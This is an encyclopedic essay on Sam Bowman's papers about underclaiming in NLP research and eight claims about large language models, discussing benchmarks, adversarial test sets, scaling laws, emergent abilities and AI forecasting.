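# Sam Bowman's "The Dangers of Underclaiming" and "Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models"

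## The two papers, their origins and their readers

Samuel R. Bowman researches natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. He is an associate professor at New York University (NYU), currently on leave, and works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote two short papers about how people describe language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he warned fellow researchers that overstating these systems' failures damages the field's credibility and leaves society unprepared for more capable systems. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) is a survey for readers outside the field. Its eight claims concern what the models can do, how well their developers control them, and how easily a short trial can mislead people.

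### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that might come next. It can write a page by repeatedly choosing a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. A large language model, or LLM, learns to make these predictions from a vast collection of writing.

Developers build a large language model in two stages. Bowman compares the first, pretraining, to autocomplete. An artificial neural network, a very large set of adjustable numerical connections, takes in a text one word at a time and predicts the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the connections slightly so that the network gives the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. The text can exceed a trillion words, and pretraining accounts for much of the data and computing time a model requires.

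After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. Someone who types "Write a letter to my landlord" may get another writing exercise back, because on the web one exercise often follows another. Fine-tuning, the second stage, is further training that adapts the model to a task or a way of behaving. Developers train it on good human examples, or they strengthen and weaken particular behaviours according to people's judgments of its answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still divides the process this way and calls the second stage post-training. In 2021, NLP researchers often used "fine-tuning" more narrowly, to mean training a pretrained model such as Google's BERT (2018) further on a single task.

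They compared the results using benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that give each system a score. Bowman became known for building them. As a doctoral student he led the work on SNLI (2015), a collection of sentence pairs that tests whether a system can tell if the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. MultiNLI (2018) applied the same task to more kinds of writing. GLUE (2019) combined several language tasks into one score, and SuperGLUE, a harder successor, followed the same year. He also co-wrote a 2018 paper showing that the people who wrote the sentence pairs for SNLI and MultiNLI had left clues in their wording, so a program could often guess the right answer without looking at the first sentence.

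### Bowman's career

According to The Next Platform (2023), a trade publication on large-scale computing, Bowman trained in linguistics, earning a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2011 and a doctorate from Stanford in 2016. Bowman says his doctorate was for work on early neural network models for text. He then joined NYU.

Bowman's employer changed between the two papers. *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, which appeared in print in May 2022, lists only his NYU affiliation, and his older NYU homepage dates his research leave from that summer. By April 2023, when *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* came out, he was on sabbatical at Anthropic, and the paper lists both institutions. He was therefore an academic when he criticized other academics for understating what language models can do, and was working at a company that develops them when he published his guide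 for outsiders.

Bowman has stayed at Anthropic beyond his sabbatical. He now describes his job there as technical AI safety and his leave from NYU as long-term. From 2022 to 2024 he also led an Alignment Research Group at the university. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. According to his profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he leads a group at Anthropic that works on alignment and the welfare of AI systems, with a particular focus on evaluation.

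### A paper about hype, and about AI risk

NLP researchers had reasons to be wary of reported progress in 2021. Studies in the preceding years had shown that models with impressive benchmark scores were brittle and failed on inputs that people handled easily. Bowman concedes that it is rational to distrust a high score when earlier ones have so often led to disappointment. He also gives examples of hype from inside and outside the field. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues claimed that their machine translation system had reached parity with human translators. Bowman judges this a severe overstatement and cites four later papers. In 2017 the Huffington Post ran the headline "Facebook Shuts Down AI Robot After It Creates Its Own Language". Such hype can do harm by encouraging companies to use unreliable systems in high-stakes settings.

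Bowman posted his paper on 15 October 2021 under the title *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*. He later renamed it *The Dangers of Underclaiming* and published it in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading NLP conference (Bowman, 2022). Bowman argues that NLP researchers trying to avoid hype often make misleading claims about the limits of their best systems, which he calls underclaiming. He argues that this undermines the credibility they need to prevent harm from present systems and hides progress that society should prepare for.

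Bowman also meant the paper to introduce ordinary NLP researchers to AI risk, specifically the argument that highly capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Conversations at the field's conferences had persuaded him that a large majority of active researchers either did not know the argument or saw no connection between it and language models. He invited criticism of the draft before submitting it to the conference. One reader warned that "short-term harms" might sound as if he thought those harms unimportant, so he changed it to "present-day harms", which remains in the published abstract.

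A reader who stops at that abstract could miss the second purpose, because Bowman mentions "potentially enormous impacts of more distant future advances" there but not catastrophe. In the body, he gives a full section to the literature on catastrophic risk because, he says, NLP papers rarely discuss it. He observes that NLP researchers and risk researchers had hardly interacted, even though the risk researchers were turning to language models. He says a single foundation had given more than $200 million to research on catastrophic risk.

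Bowman argues that NLP researchers should engage with the worry whether or not they share it. If the concerns are sound, he says, NLP should move effort from making models larger to understanding, controlling and testing them, and should press for better oversight of large-scale research. If they rest on a misunderstanding, NLP researchers are well placed to correct it, which could free the money for other uses and make public or regulatory pressure less likely to stifle useful technology. This is a shrewd way to address a sceptical audience, but it also means that the paper never has to establish how likely a catastrophe is. Bowman does not call any of the arguments conclusive.

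### What NLP researchers believed in 2022

In the spring of 2022, Julian Michael, Bowman and colleagues surveyed opinion in the field by putting a series of contested statements to people who publish at ACL venues, and 480 responded. They published the results the next year as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They called the survey a "metasurvey" because it also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers.

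Bowman uses two of the results in his 2023 essay. The first is that 36% of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That share is surprisingly high if most people in the field did not know the arguments, as Bowman had supposed a few months earlier, but it does not show that he was wrong. The respondents chose to take part, and people with strong views may have been more willing to do so. "Plausible" is also a low bar, and the statement does not specify how the catastrophe would happen. Someone worried about an automated weapons system misreading a radar signal could agree without having read any of the literature Bowman had in mind.

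The second result concerns how far language models can go. In the survey, taken only months before ChatGPT came out, 51% of respondents agreed that "strong inductive biases" designed by experts would be necessary to solve some important real-world problems in practice. An inductive bias is an assumption that designers build into a system before it learns from data; the survey's examples included universal grammar and symbolic systems. If these respondents were right, Bowman notes, there would be a limit to what developers could achieve by training larger models on more text. Here too the wording is mild, because a person can think that *some* important problems need built-in expertise and still expect larger models and more text to be enough for most of them.

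### A survey for outsiders

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Journalists, legislators and scholars from many disciplines suddenly had to form a view of language models. By then Bowman had spent a couple of months on a paper for them, and he submitted *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* to a public preprint server on 2 April 2023. On his NYU site he explained that he wanted government and civil society fully involved in deciding what to do with the technology, and that the paper covered points newcomers might easily miss. He had considered calling it "Eight Ways that Large Language Models are a Weird Technology".

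In short form, the eight claims are these:

1. Models become more capable in a predictable way as developers spend more on them, even without new design ideas.
2. Many important behaviours emerge unpredictably along the way.
3. Models often seem to form and use internal representations of the outside world.
4. Nobody has a reliable technique for steering their behaviour.
5. Experts cannot yet interpret their inner workings.
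6. Human performance on a task is not a ceiling for a model.
7. A model need not express the values of its creators, or those found in web text.
8. Brief interactions with a model often mislead.

Bowman says "Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models" takes all its evidence and most of its arguments from earlier work, and he asks readers to cite the originals. He also says its claims reflect opinions "reasonably widely shared" among the researchers, "largely based in private labs", who had been developing the models. The survey of the year before had found academic and industrial NLP researchers split over whether the approach would suffice, so the essay does not represent a consensus of the whole field. On his NYU site, Bowman added that some of the claims were still controversial.

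Bowman was not a neutral observer either, since he worked at Anthropic, which sells language models. The first claim in "Eight Things" is good news for any company that wants investors to pay for a larger model, and Bowman himself calls such predictions a powerful tool for driving investment. In the fourth and fifth, he in effect admits that the companies neither fully control nor fully understand what they sell, which is much less convenient for them. He says he does not mean the claims to be normative in any significant way, and that people outside the core technical community should lead the decision about what to do. He also leaves aside whether language models "understand" language, whether they could be conscious and whether their rapid progress is a good thing.

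*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* draws on the earlier paper at one point. To support the eighth claim, Bowman cites *The Dangers of Underclaiming* for the principle that one model's consistent failure at a task is far from enough to show that no other model can do it. He had addressed that principle in 2022 to colleagues who wrote about model failures professionally, and was now offering it to people who might judge a chatbot after trying it for ten minutes.

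### Who took the essay up

"Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models" found readers within days. On 5 April the software developer Simon Willison recommended it on his blog as "succinct, readable and dense with valuable information" (Willison 2023, *5th April 2023*). *Eight Things to Know about LLMS* (2023), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the list of claims and called the paper "a good overview". The Next Platform recommended the essay on 10 April. *Large Language Models* (2023), an academic paper that calls for more nuance in debates about these systems, also lists the essay among its references.

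Notices like these show that people read the essay and shared it, but not that it changed anyone's decisions. They came from programmers, economists and the computing press, but Bowman had also hoped to reach lawmakers and advocates.

The law professor James Grimmelmann reviewed the essay in *Words of Wisdom*, published on 20 June 2023 on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work to one another. He called it "table stakes" for anyone who wanted to join the legal debates about AI, and he connected several of its claims to legal doctrine. If models use internal representations of the world, courts may have to decide when to regard a chatbot as a mere algorithm for generating text and when to ask whether it acted with "actual malice", a test from defamation law. If experts cannot interpret a model, it becomes hard to settle questions that depend on what happened inside it, such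 as whether a defendant subconsciously copied a plaintiff's work.

However, Grimmelmann's summary departs from the essay in two places. He says that language models only predict the statistical properties of text, whereas Bowman warns that this description, even where it is technically correct, can give a misleading picture of the representations that models develop. Grimmelmann also infers from the sixth claim that progress has no necessary limit and might continue indefinitely. Bowman claims only that human performance does not set the limit. When he discusses how far the models might go, he says that few limits are widely agreed on, then reports that 51% of his colleagues expected one.

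## How reports of failure can understate what models can do

In most of Bowman's examples of underclaiming, later authors cite a careful experiment or valid argument for something it does not establish. He describes four ways this happens: authors cite old failures as current, analysts study older models, readers apply an argument about meaning too broadly, and researchers build tests from one model's mistakes.

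### Old failures and slow analysis

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested reading-comprehension systems on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. They used a simple algorithm to add a distracting sentence to each passage, which fooled many of the best systems of the time but not people. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a system's answer overlaps with the correct one. The harder set counts a system's worst result over several distracting sentences, and the easier set uses one picked at random.

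| System | Year | Original questions | Harder adversarial set | Easier adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

ReasoNet, the best system Jia and Liang studied in 2017, predates pretraining. Two years later, pretrained models made about half as many errors on the same questions. Yet authors kept citing the 2017 result without saying which systems had failed. Bowman quotes an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen that uses the result to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

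Bowman is right that the citation misleads, but his own figures show that the weakness remained. Adding a distracting sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. An author writing in 2020 could have cited the newer numbers as some support for the claim that such sentences still confused pretrained models.

Even researchers who run new experiments often run them on old models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. Anyone reviewing the literature would therefore have compared the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of their predecessors. On one small test of common-sense reasoning, for example, BERT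 did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. The two models were so alike in design that the analysts could usually have run the same experiment on both.

Ten papers from one conference are a small sample, and when Bowman repeated the exercise for a conference in late 2021, he found a median lag of two years. A paper about an old model such as BERT also isn't underclaiming if it makes clear that its findings are about that model.

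In a much larger count, *Frontier Lag* (2026) identified 18,574 papers published since 2022 that evaluate large language models, and compared the models they tested with the best one available at the time of the test. On an index that combines many measures of ability, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Perhaps authors who record the date also choose newer models, or perhaps the audit exaggerates the gap for many other papers by dating their tests too late. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text it examined gave a test date. About half of the abstracts it checked drew conclusions about "AI" in general, the kind of generalization from one system to a whole technology that Bowman criticized.

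In medicine, the lag is longest for randomised trials, which readers are likely to trust most. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model family named in a study to the study's publication. By the second quarter of 2026, the average was about a year and a half. Randomised trials tested models more than a year older than those in the paper's baseline category, while preprints tested slightly newer ones. The average lag would have reached 2.7 years if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023 instead of switching to newer ones.

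These lags are shorter than the three years Bowman found, but developers now replace models faster. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 studies, chosen deliberately rather than at random. The newest model in a study was typically about nine months old at publication, and in most studies a successor had already replaced at least one of the model families tested. According to the audit, age alone does not prove a study wrong. An old study can remain the best evidence about what happened at the time, and a test only 20 days old can mislead if its authors do not report how they ran it.

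### An argument about meaning

Bowman's third example is an argument rather than an experiment. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, because text contains only the form of language. Bowman accepts this under some definitions of "meaning". If meaning is the relation between words and things outside language, a system that encounters only words has no access to it.

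On that definition, however, a translation program works without meaning even if it uses a rich internal model of the world for every sentence, as long as it learned that model from text. The argument therefore has no implications for how well the program translates. It also doesn't settle what happens when developers train a model on images as well, or fine-tune it to label text.

Authors who cited Bender and Koller often drew predictions anyway. Utama and colleagues (2020) cited them to support the claim that fine-tuned models exploit biased patterns in the data instead of understanding language better, but only an experiment could show that. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) made an odder mistake. They cited the paper as showing that nothing can learn meaning from form alone, then gave this as the reason for a new training technique. The technique still used form alone, so it could not have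 solved their problem if the argument had identified that problem correctly.

### Tests built from a model's own mistakes

Researchers make an adversarially collected test set by asking a particular model questions and keeping the ones it gets wrong. The resulting test is hard, but its scores are difficult to interpret.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A gets 2% of all questions wrong. Examiners question it until they have 1,000 errors, then publish those 1,000 questions as a test. Model A scores 0%. Model B gets 10% of all questions wrong, but its errors are independent of A's, so it fails about 100 of the 1,000 questions and scores about 90%. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that B was far better, although A makes a fifth as many mistakes across all questions.

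In general, a model's score on this test is the probability that it correctly answers a question that A failed, so the score partly measures how much the model resembles A. A model C that also fails 2% of all questions, including half of the ones A fails, would score 50%. B would probably score below 90%, because some questions are hard for every model and real errors are therefore seldom independent. A would score zero whether or not errors are independent, because the examiners chose only questions that A had failed.

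Examiners could make a competent person score 0% in the same way, by choosing only questions on which that person disagrees with the majority. They could find enough of these because careful people disagree about the answers to many questions about language. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability. He objects, for example, to Talmor and colleagues (2020), who used such results to claim that language models take no account of negation.

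In the paper, Bowman sets aside whether these tests can at least rank models. In his slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he argues that they cannot, for the reason illustrated by the example in which B wrongly ranks above A. He still recommends hunting for a model's errors to analyse it or to collect training data. For benchmarks, he recommends the slower method of having careful workers collect a representative sample of the language in question and check every example.

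The Stanford linguist Chris Potts, one of Bowman's doctoral advisers, views adversarial testing more favorably. In *Podcast episode*, an interview with Bowman, Potts (2023) argued that the public will try to break any system a company releases, so its developers should try first. Bowman agreed and said he also liked measuring how many attempts people need to make a model fail. This measure avoids the problem in the example above, because people would need far more attempts to make A fail than to make B fail.

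### Who is misled, and what harm follows

"The Dangers of Underclaiming" focuses mainly on how NLP researchers mislead one another. Bowman worries that the field's consensus may understate what its systems can do, and he told Potts that he objected much more to how researchers talked among themselves than to what they told the press. He also says that funders, reporters and companies may stop trusting a field that lets false claims stand. Policymakers are only some of the "outside stakeholders" whom researchers may need to persuade.

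The companies and agencies that operate language systems, by contrast, can see for themselves what a system does. The first harm Bowman describes depends on this. For example, a company might use a model to screen job applications. Researchers who worry about bias may be tempted to say that the model does not understand language, hoping that the company will drop it. But if the company's managers find that the model saves time and picks candidates they like, they have little reason to believe the researchers. They may then ignore an accurate warning that the model treats women unfairly. The danger is greatest when the people who benefit from a system are not the people it harms, as in this example.

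The second harm is longer-term. Bowman expects better language systems to cause upheaval in education, medicine and law, and to make surveillance and misinformation more effective. Technical safeguards and new rules take time to prepare, so people must start before the systems arrive. Researchers who deny that there has been progress will struggle to persuade anyone to start early, and may not see the need themselves.

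Both arguments are plausible, but Bowman offers no data for either. He posted a draft on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and suggested that playing down a system's abilities might be the wrong way to reduce harm. In *All of Pattern's Comments + Replies*, a reader called Pattern asked, "Is there any empirical base which could be used to estimate this". Bowman replied in *NLP Position Paper*, which contains his forum post and the replies to it, that this was "a missed opportunity" he had lacked the time and expertise to pursue. He suspected that other applied sciences had been through something similar, but he knew of no good analogy. The published version doesn't include one, so his claim that underclaiming backfires on its authors remains a conjecture about how managers react to criticism.

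### Why authors underclaim

Another commenter on the forum accepted Bowman's criticisms of particular papers but doubted his explanation that underclaiming is an overreaction to hype. The commenter thought ordinary academic incentives explained it better, because authors disparage earlier systems to make their own look impressive, exaggerate the problem they set out to solve, and copy citations without checking them. Some of Bowman's examples fit this account well, since an author who says existing systems fail and then presents a new one that succeeds probably isn't trying to dampen enthusiasm for the technology.

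Another commenter gave the example of a paper on Delphi, a model that makes moral judgments. The abstract compared Delphi's 91% accuracy with 52% for the general-purpose model GPT-3, but did not mention that GPT-3 reached about 84% with better prompts and a few examples.

Bowman replied that the explanation based on incentives "all sounds right". An earlier draft had included a section on such motives, but he cut it partly for space and partly because authors who felt accused might stop reading. He added that a growing share of NLP researchers analysed models or built datasets, and so had no new system to promote, but he conceded that his framing was "a little bit too charitable". The published abstract still attributes underclaiming to hype. A warning about unintended consequences might sway someone who underclaims out of caution, but it would not sway someone who gains from making a rival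 system look bad, so reviewers would have to object in those cases.

### The reporting rule

Bowman does give reviewers something to enforce. His rule asks anyone who describes a model's failure on a test to make three things clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the current state of the art;
3. whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

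Bowman modelled his rule on the "Bender Rule", named after Emily Bender, which is that NLP researchers should name the languages they study. Following either rule takes only a sentence or two.

Bowman says he intended the rule to cover failures but not successes. Developers try to preserve what a model does well and fix what it does badly, so a reported success is likely to hold for later models, while a reported failure may soon be out of date.

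This is a reasonable bet about what developers will do, but they do not always succeed. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about a review of mental-health studies, points out that "GPT-4" referred to several versions over the period reviewed. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. A report of the earlier success would have misled anyone using the later version. This also suggests that "what kind of model" is too loose a requirement, since a paper can name GPT-4 correctly and still leave readers unsure which version it tested.

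A reported success can also be false from the start, if the test questions were in the model's training data or if someone picked the best of many attempts. Bowman's reason for the asymmetry concerns only how quickly true reports go out of date, so it doesn't excuse authors from explaining how they obtained a success. A matching rule for successes would be as easy to follow.

### Is hype the greater danger?

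Bowman says that underclaiming is more dangerous than it might seem, but he does not say that it does more damage than hype. Others weigh the two dangers differently. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues collected cases of organisations deploying AI systems that did not work. They complained that policymakers, journalists and even critics tend to assume that the products work, and so argue about ethics before anyone has checked whether they do.

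Their cases weaken Bowman's argument about operators because it assumes that the people running a system can tell whether it works, and often they cannot. For example, a manager who never hears what became of the rejected applicants cannot tell whether a screening tool works well. When a product does fail, it is useful to say so plainly.

There is evidence of overclaiming in research too. Adrian de Wynter's *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2025) assessed more than 2,000 papers on language models from 2020 to 2024 and found that more and more of them claimed that models can reason but did not use human evaluation.

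Potts said he receives emails from strangers who want to do things like predict the success of job applications with a model trained on film reviews. He feels an urge to tell them "No way", even if that undersells what some better system could do, because it might prevent real harm. Bowman agreed that such projects were a bad idea, but he thought researchers could show in detail how they would go wrong without making a general claim that the technology does not work.

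That answer suits someone with time and evidence, but it works less well for outside researchers when companies release new models faster than anyone can study them. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the law professor Julia Powles argues for peer-reviewed studies because, she says, the only other checks on AI development are inside the companies. If readers dismissed every study of a superseded model, they would have to rely on those companies' own accounts. Bowman's rule does not require readers to dismiss these studies, since an author who states the model's age can still publish the finding.

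So far, the harm to people from hype is better documented than the harm from underclaiming. Bowman's argument is strongest on preparing for future systems, where a mistake wastes years that can't be recovered.

### The rule applied to Apple's puzzles

A dispute from June 2025 shows how much difference the rule can make. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models' accuracy fell to zero.

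Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as an author. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 15 disks require 32,767, more than a model could write out within its length limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the Apple team had marked models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models did well. He later said that the reply was partly a joke and contained errors. The length limit also doesn't explain all the failures, because models were already failing at around ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves.

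The Apple paper follows Bowman's rule fairly well. It names the models it tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. They were not badly out of date, though the paper should have mentioned that stronger models had come out in the preceding weeks. The puzzles were not chosen because a particular model had failed them, but the paper did raise their difficulty until every model failed.

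The rule would not have caught the most important faults. An author could follow it and still set an impossible task, or require a form of answer that is itself the obstacle. An author could also still go from failure on long puzzles to a title that calls the models' thinking an illusion, much as earlier authors went from Bender and Koller's argument to claims about performance. The rule would be more useful for people who cite the paper now, because anyone who presents those results in late 2026 as a limit of "AI" would have to add that the models date from early 2025.

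## The 2023 essay on ability: scaling, surprise and testing

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* is about how researchers describe existing models. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman also discusses future models. He says developers can precisely forecast the next model's average performance but have little idea which skills it will have.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of small training runs and then extend to larger ones. In its simplest form, it is

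*L* = (*c* / *N*)<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *N* is the size of the model, and *c* and *a* are positive constants that researchers estimate from the small runs. *L* is the model's average prediction error, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next. Similar curves relate the error to the amount of training text and computation.

If *a* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in model size lowers the error by about 11%. The improvement is dependable but slow, since halving the error would take a model about a million times larger.

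Bowman's main example is OpenAI's GPT series. The original GPT could do simple text-labelling tasks but generally couldn't write coherent text, whereas GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language work. He says the designs hardly differ, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 20,000 times more computation, more text and a larger network. For GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted a key overall measure of performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed.

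A model's average error over all kinds of text reveals little about any one skill. Addition, for example, makes up a tiny share of what people write, so a model could go from failing at it to succeeding with almost no change in its average error. Bowman points to BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 varied tasks. Overall performance tends to rise with scale, but performance on individual tasks may rise gradually, jump, stay level, get worse or go up and down. He therefore says a company is "buying a mystery box" when it pays for a larger model.

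GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from a handful of examples seems to have been discovered only after training. Several months after its public release, people found that it did better on hard problems if it wrote out its reasoning. OpenAI worked hard to remove some unwanted skills that GPT-4 initially had, including the ability to teach laypeople to prepare biological weapons.

### Are the jumps real?

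Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed most of the reported jumps to how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (words or parts of words) and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

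| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy on each token rises by about a quarter, but the all-or-nothing score rises eightfold. A weaker model that gets half of its tokens right would pass about one question in a thousand. On a test of 100 questions it would probably score zero, so nobody would see it improving. Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

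"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability could come from the choice of measure. On four-digit addition, larger GPT-3 models showed a sudden jump in scores when the whole answer had to match, but a steady improvement when scored by the number of wrong tokens. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps. The paper also produced jumps in image models by using a harsh enough measure.

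Schaeffer said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", but his experiments do not show that. As the computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024), Schaeffer's paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will jump or when.

Jason Wei, who compiled the list of emergent abilities that Bowman relies on, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. A smoother measure would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict the strict one, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Smoother measures also don't always remove the jump. For example, when models converted words into phonetic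 symbols, the curve had a large kink even under a smoother measure.

Part of this disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, found researchers using the word in at least four ways. Some mean an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, while others add that it must appear sharply and unpredictably. Some mean an ability nobody trained the model to have, and others mean almost the opposite, an ability it learned from its pretraining data.

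Rogers and Luccioni doubt that anyone has demonstrated an ability that a model wasn't trained for. If the training text contains material similar to the test, a larger model should do better because it can absorb more of that material. To rule this out, researchers would have to search the training text for anything that could have taught the skill. They have no good way to find more than close matches, and companies often keep the text secret. Rogers (2025) describes in her lecture slides a survey of 220 NLP researchers and doctoral students, most of whom did not believe in emergent properties.

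Bowman's second claim requires only that a model's abilities surprise its developers, even if the model learned them from its training text. A developer who discovers after release that a model can help someone make a weapon would be no less worried to find the instructions in that text. Schaeffer's argument challenges Bowman more seriously because, if it holds widely, developers could predict many of these abilities with finer measurements.

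### Predicting skills in advance

Researchers have since tried to do this, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). Small changes in the set-up could also alter the trend. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, scores followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another, which offered fewer answer choices.

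A team at Apple had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the curve

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*<sup>*α*</sup>

where *Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, *C* is the computation used in training, and *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. On 12 benchmarks, they predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, and were off by about two percentage points on average.

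This is good evidence that developers can forecast some skills directly. However, the team fitted the curves without models that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were noisy. The method therefore works for skills that small models already show, but developers can't use it to predict when an entirely new skill will first appear, which is the case that worries Bowman.

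Some jumps also persist under a smooth measure. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small models with copies saved throughout training. They compared ten models of each size that differed in their random starting values. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave the right token stayed very low and then jumped.

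The timing of the leap varied with the model's starting values, and some of the smallest models never showed one. The leap coincided with the model learning which earlier words to draw on. When the researchers copied that pattern into a version saved before the leap, most of the skill appeared at once. Larger models learned the skills more reliably and, on average, earlier.

These models were tiny by current standards, and the jumps occurred during training rather than between model sizes. Even so, the finding supports Bowman's claim without relying on strict scoring. If chance partly determines when a model acquires a skill, a developer who can afford only one very large training run may not be able to predict exactly which skills the model will have.

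### What forecasters expected

Bowman also cites a 2021 contest run by Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group. Professional forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57.1% and the actual score was about 68%. Both scores were also higher than the forecasts for 2024.

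Two details make this less dramatic. The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, so if it had come a day later, that year's forecasts would have looked much more accurate. The contest also included two vision benchmarks, and progress was slower than expected on the one that used deliberately altered images. Bowman leaves these out, which is reasonable in an essay on language models. He concludes only that it is worth planning for fast progress to continue.

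That was good advice. In a larger tournament in 2022, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, gave it 2.3%. AI systems did so in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

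Some later forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But a surprising result announced during the survey helped the forecasters. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement.

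Progress has continued to outrun some forecasts this year. One prediction for 2026, about how long a software task AI could complete, was made in mid-January and already looked too conservative by early March (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

### Scale or new methods?

Bowman first claims that models improve predictably with investment, "even without targeted innovation". Results on the MMLU benchmark support this. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, attributes the gains there mainly to scale, because GPT-4 set the record without any fine-tuning for the test.

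On MATH, by contrast, the 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, which had extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. The next record, 69.6% in 2023, came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics and on worked solutions.

This fits an objection Rogers and Luccioni make to the idea that scale is all a model needs. They point out that when a model does badly in some area, developers often collect or write more examples from that area, which amounts to adding human knowledge by hand. It is also hard to tell which kind of scale matters, since Google's PaLM, for example, was about 1,500 times larger than BERT and also learned from about 260 times more text.

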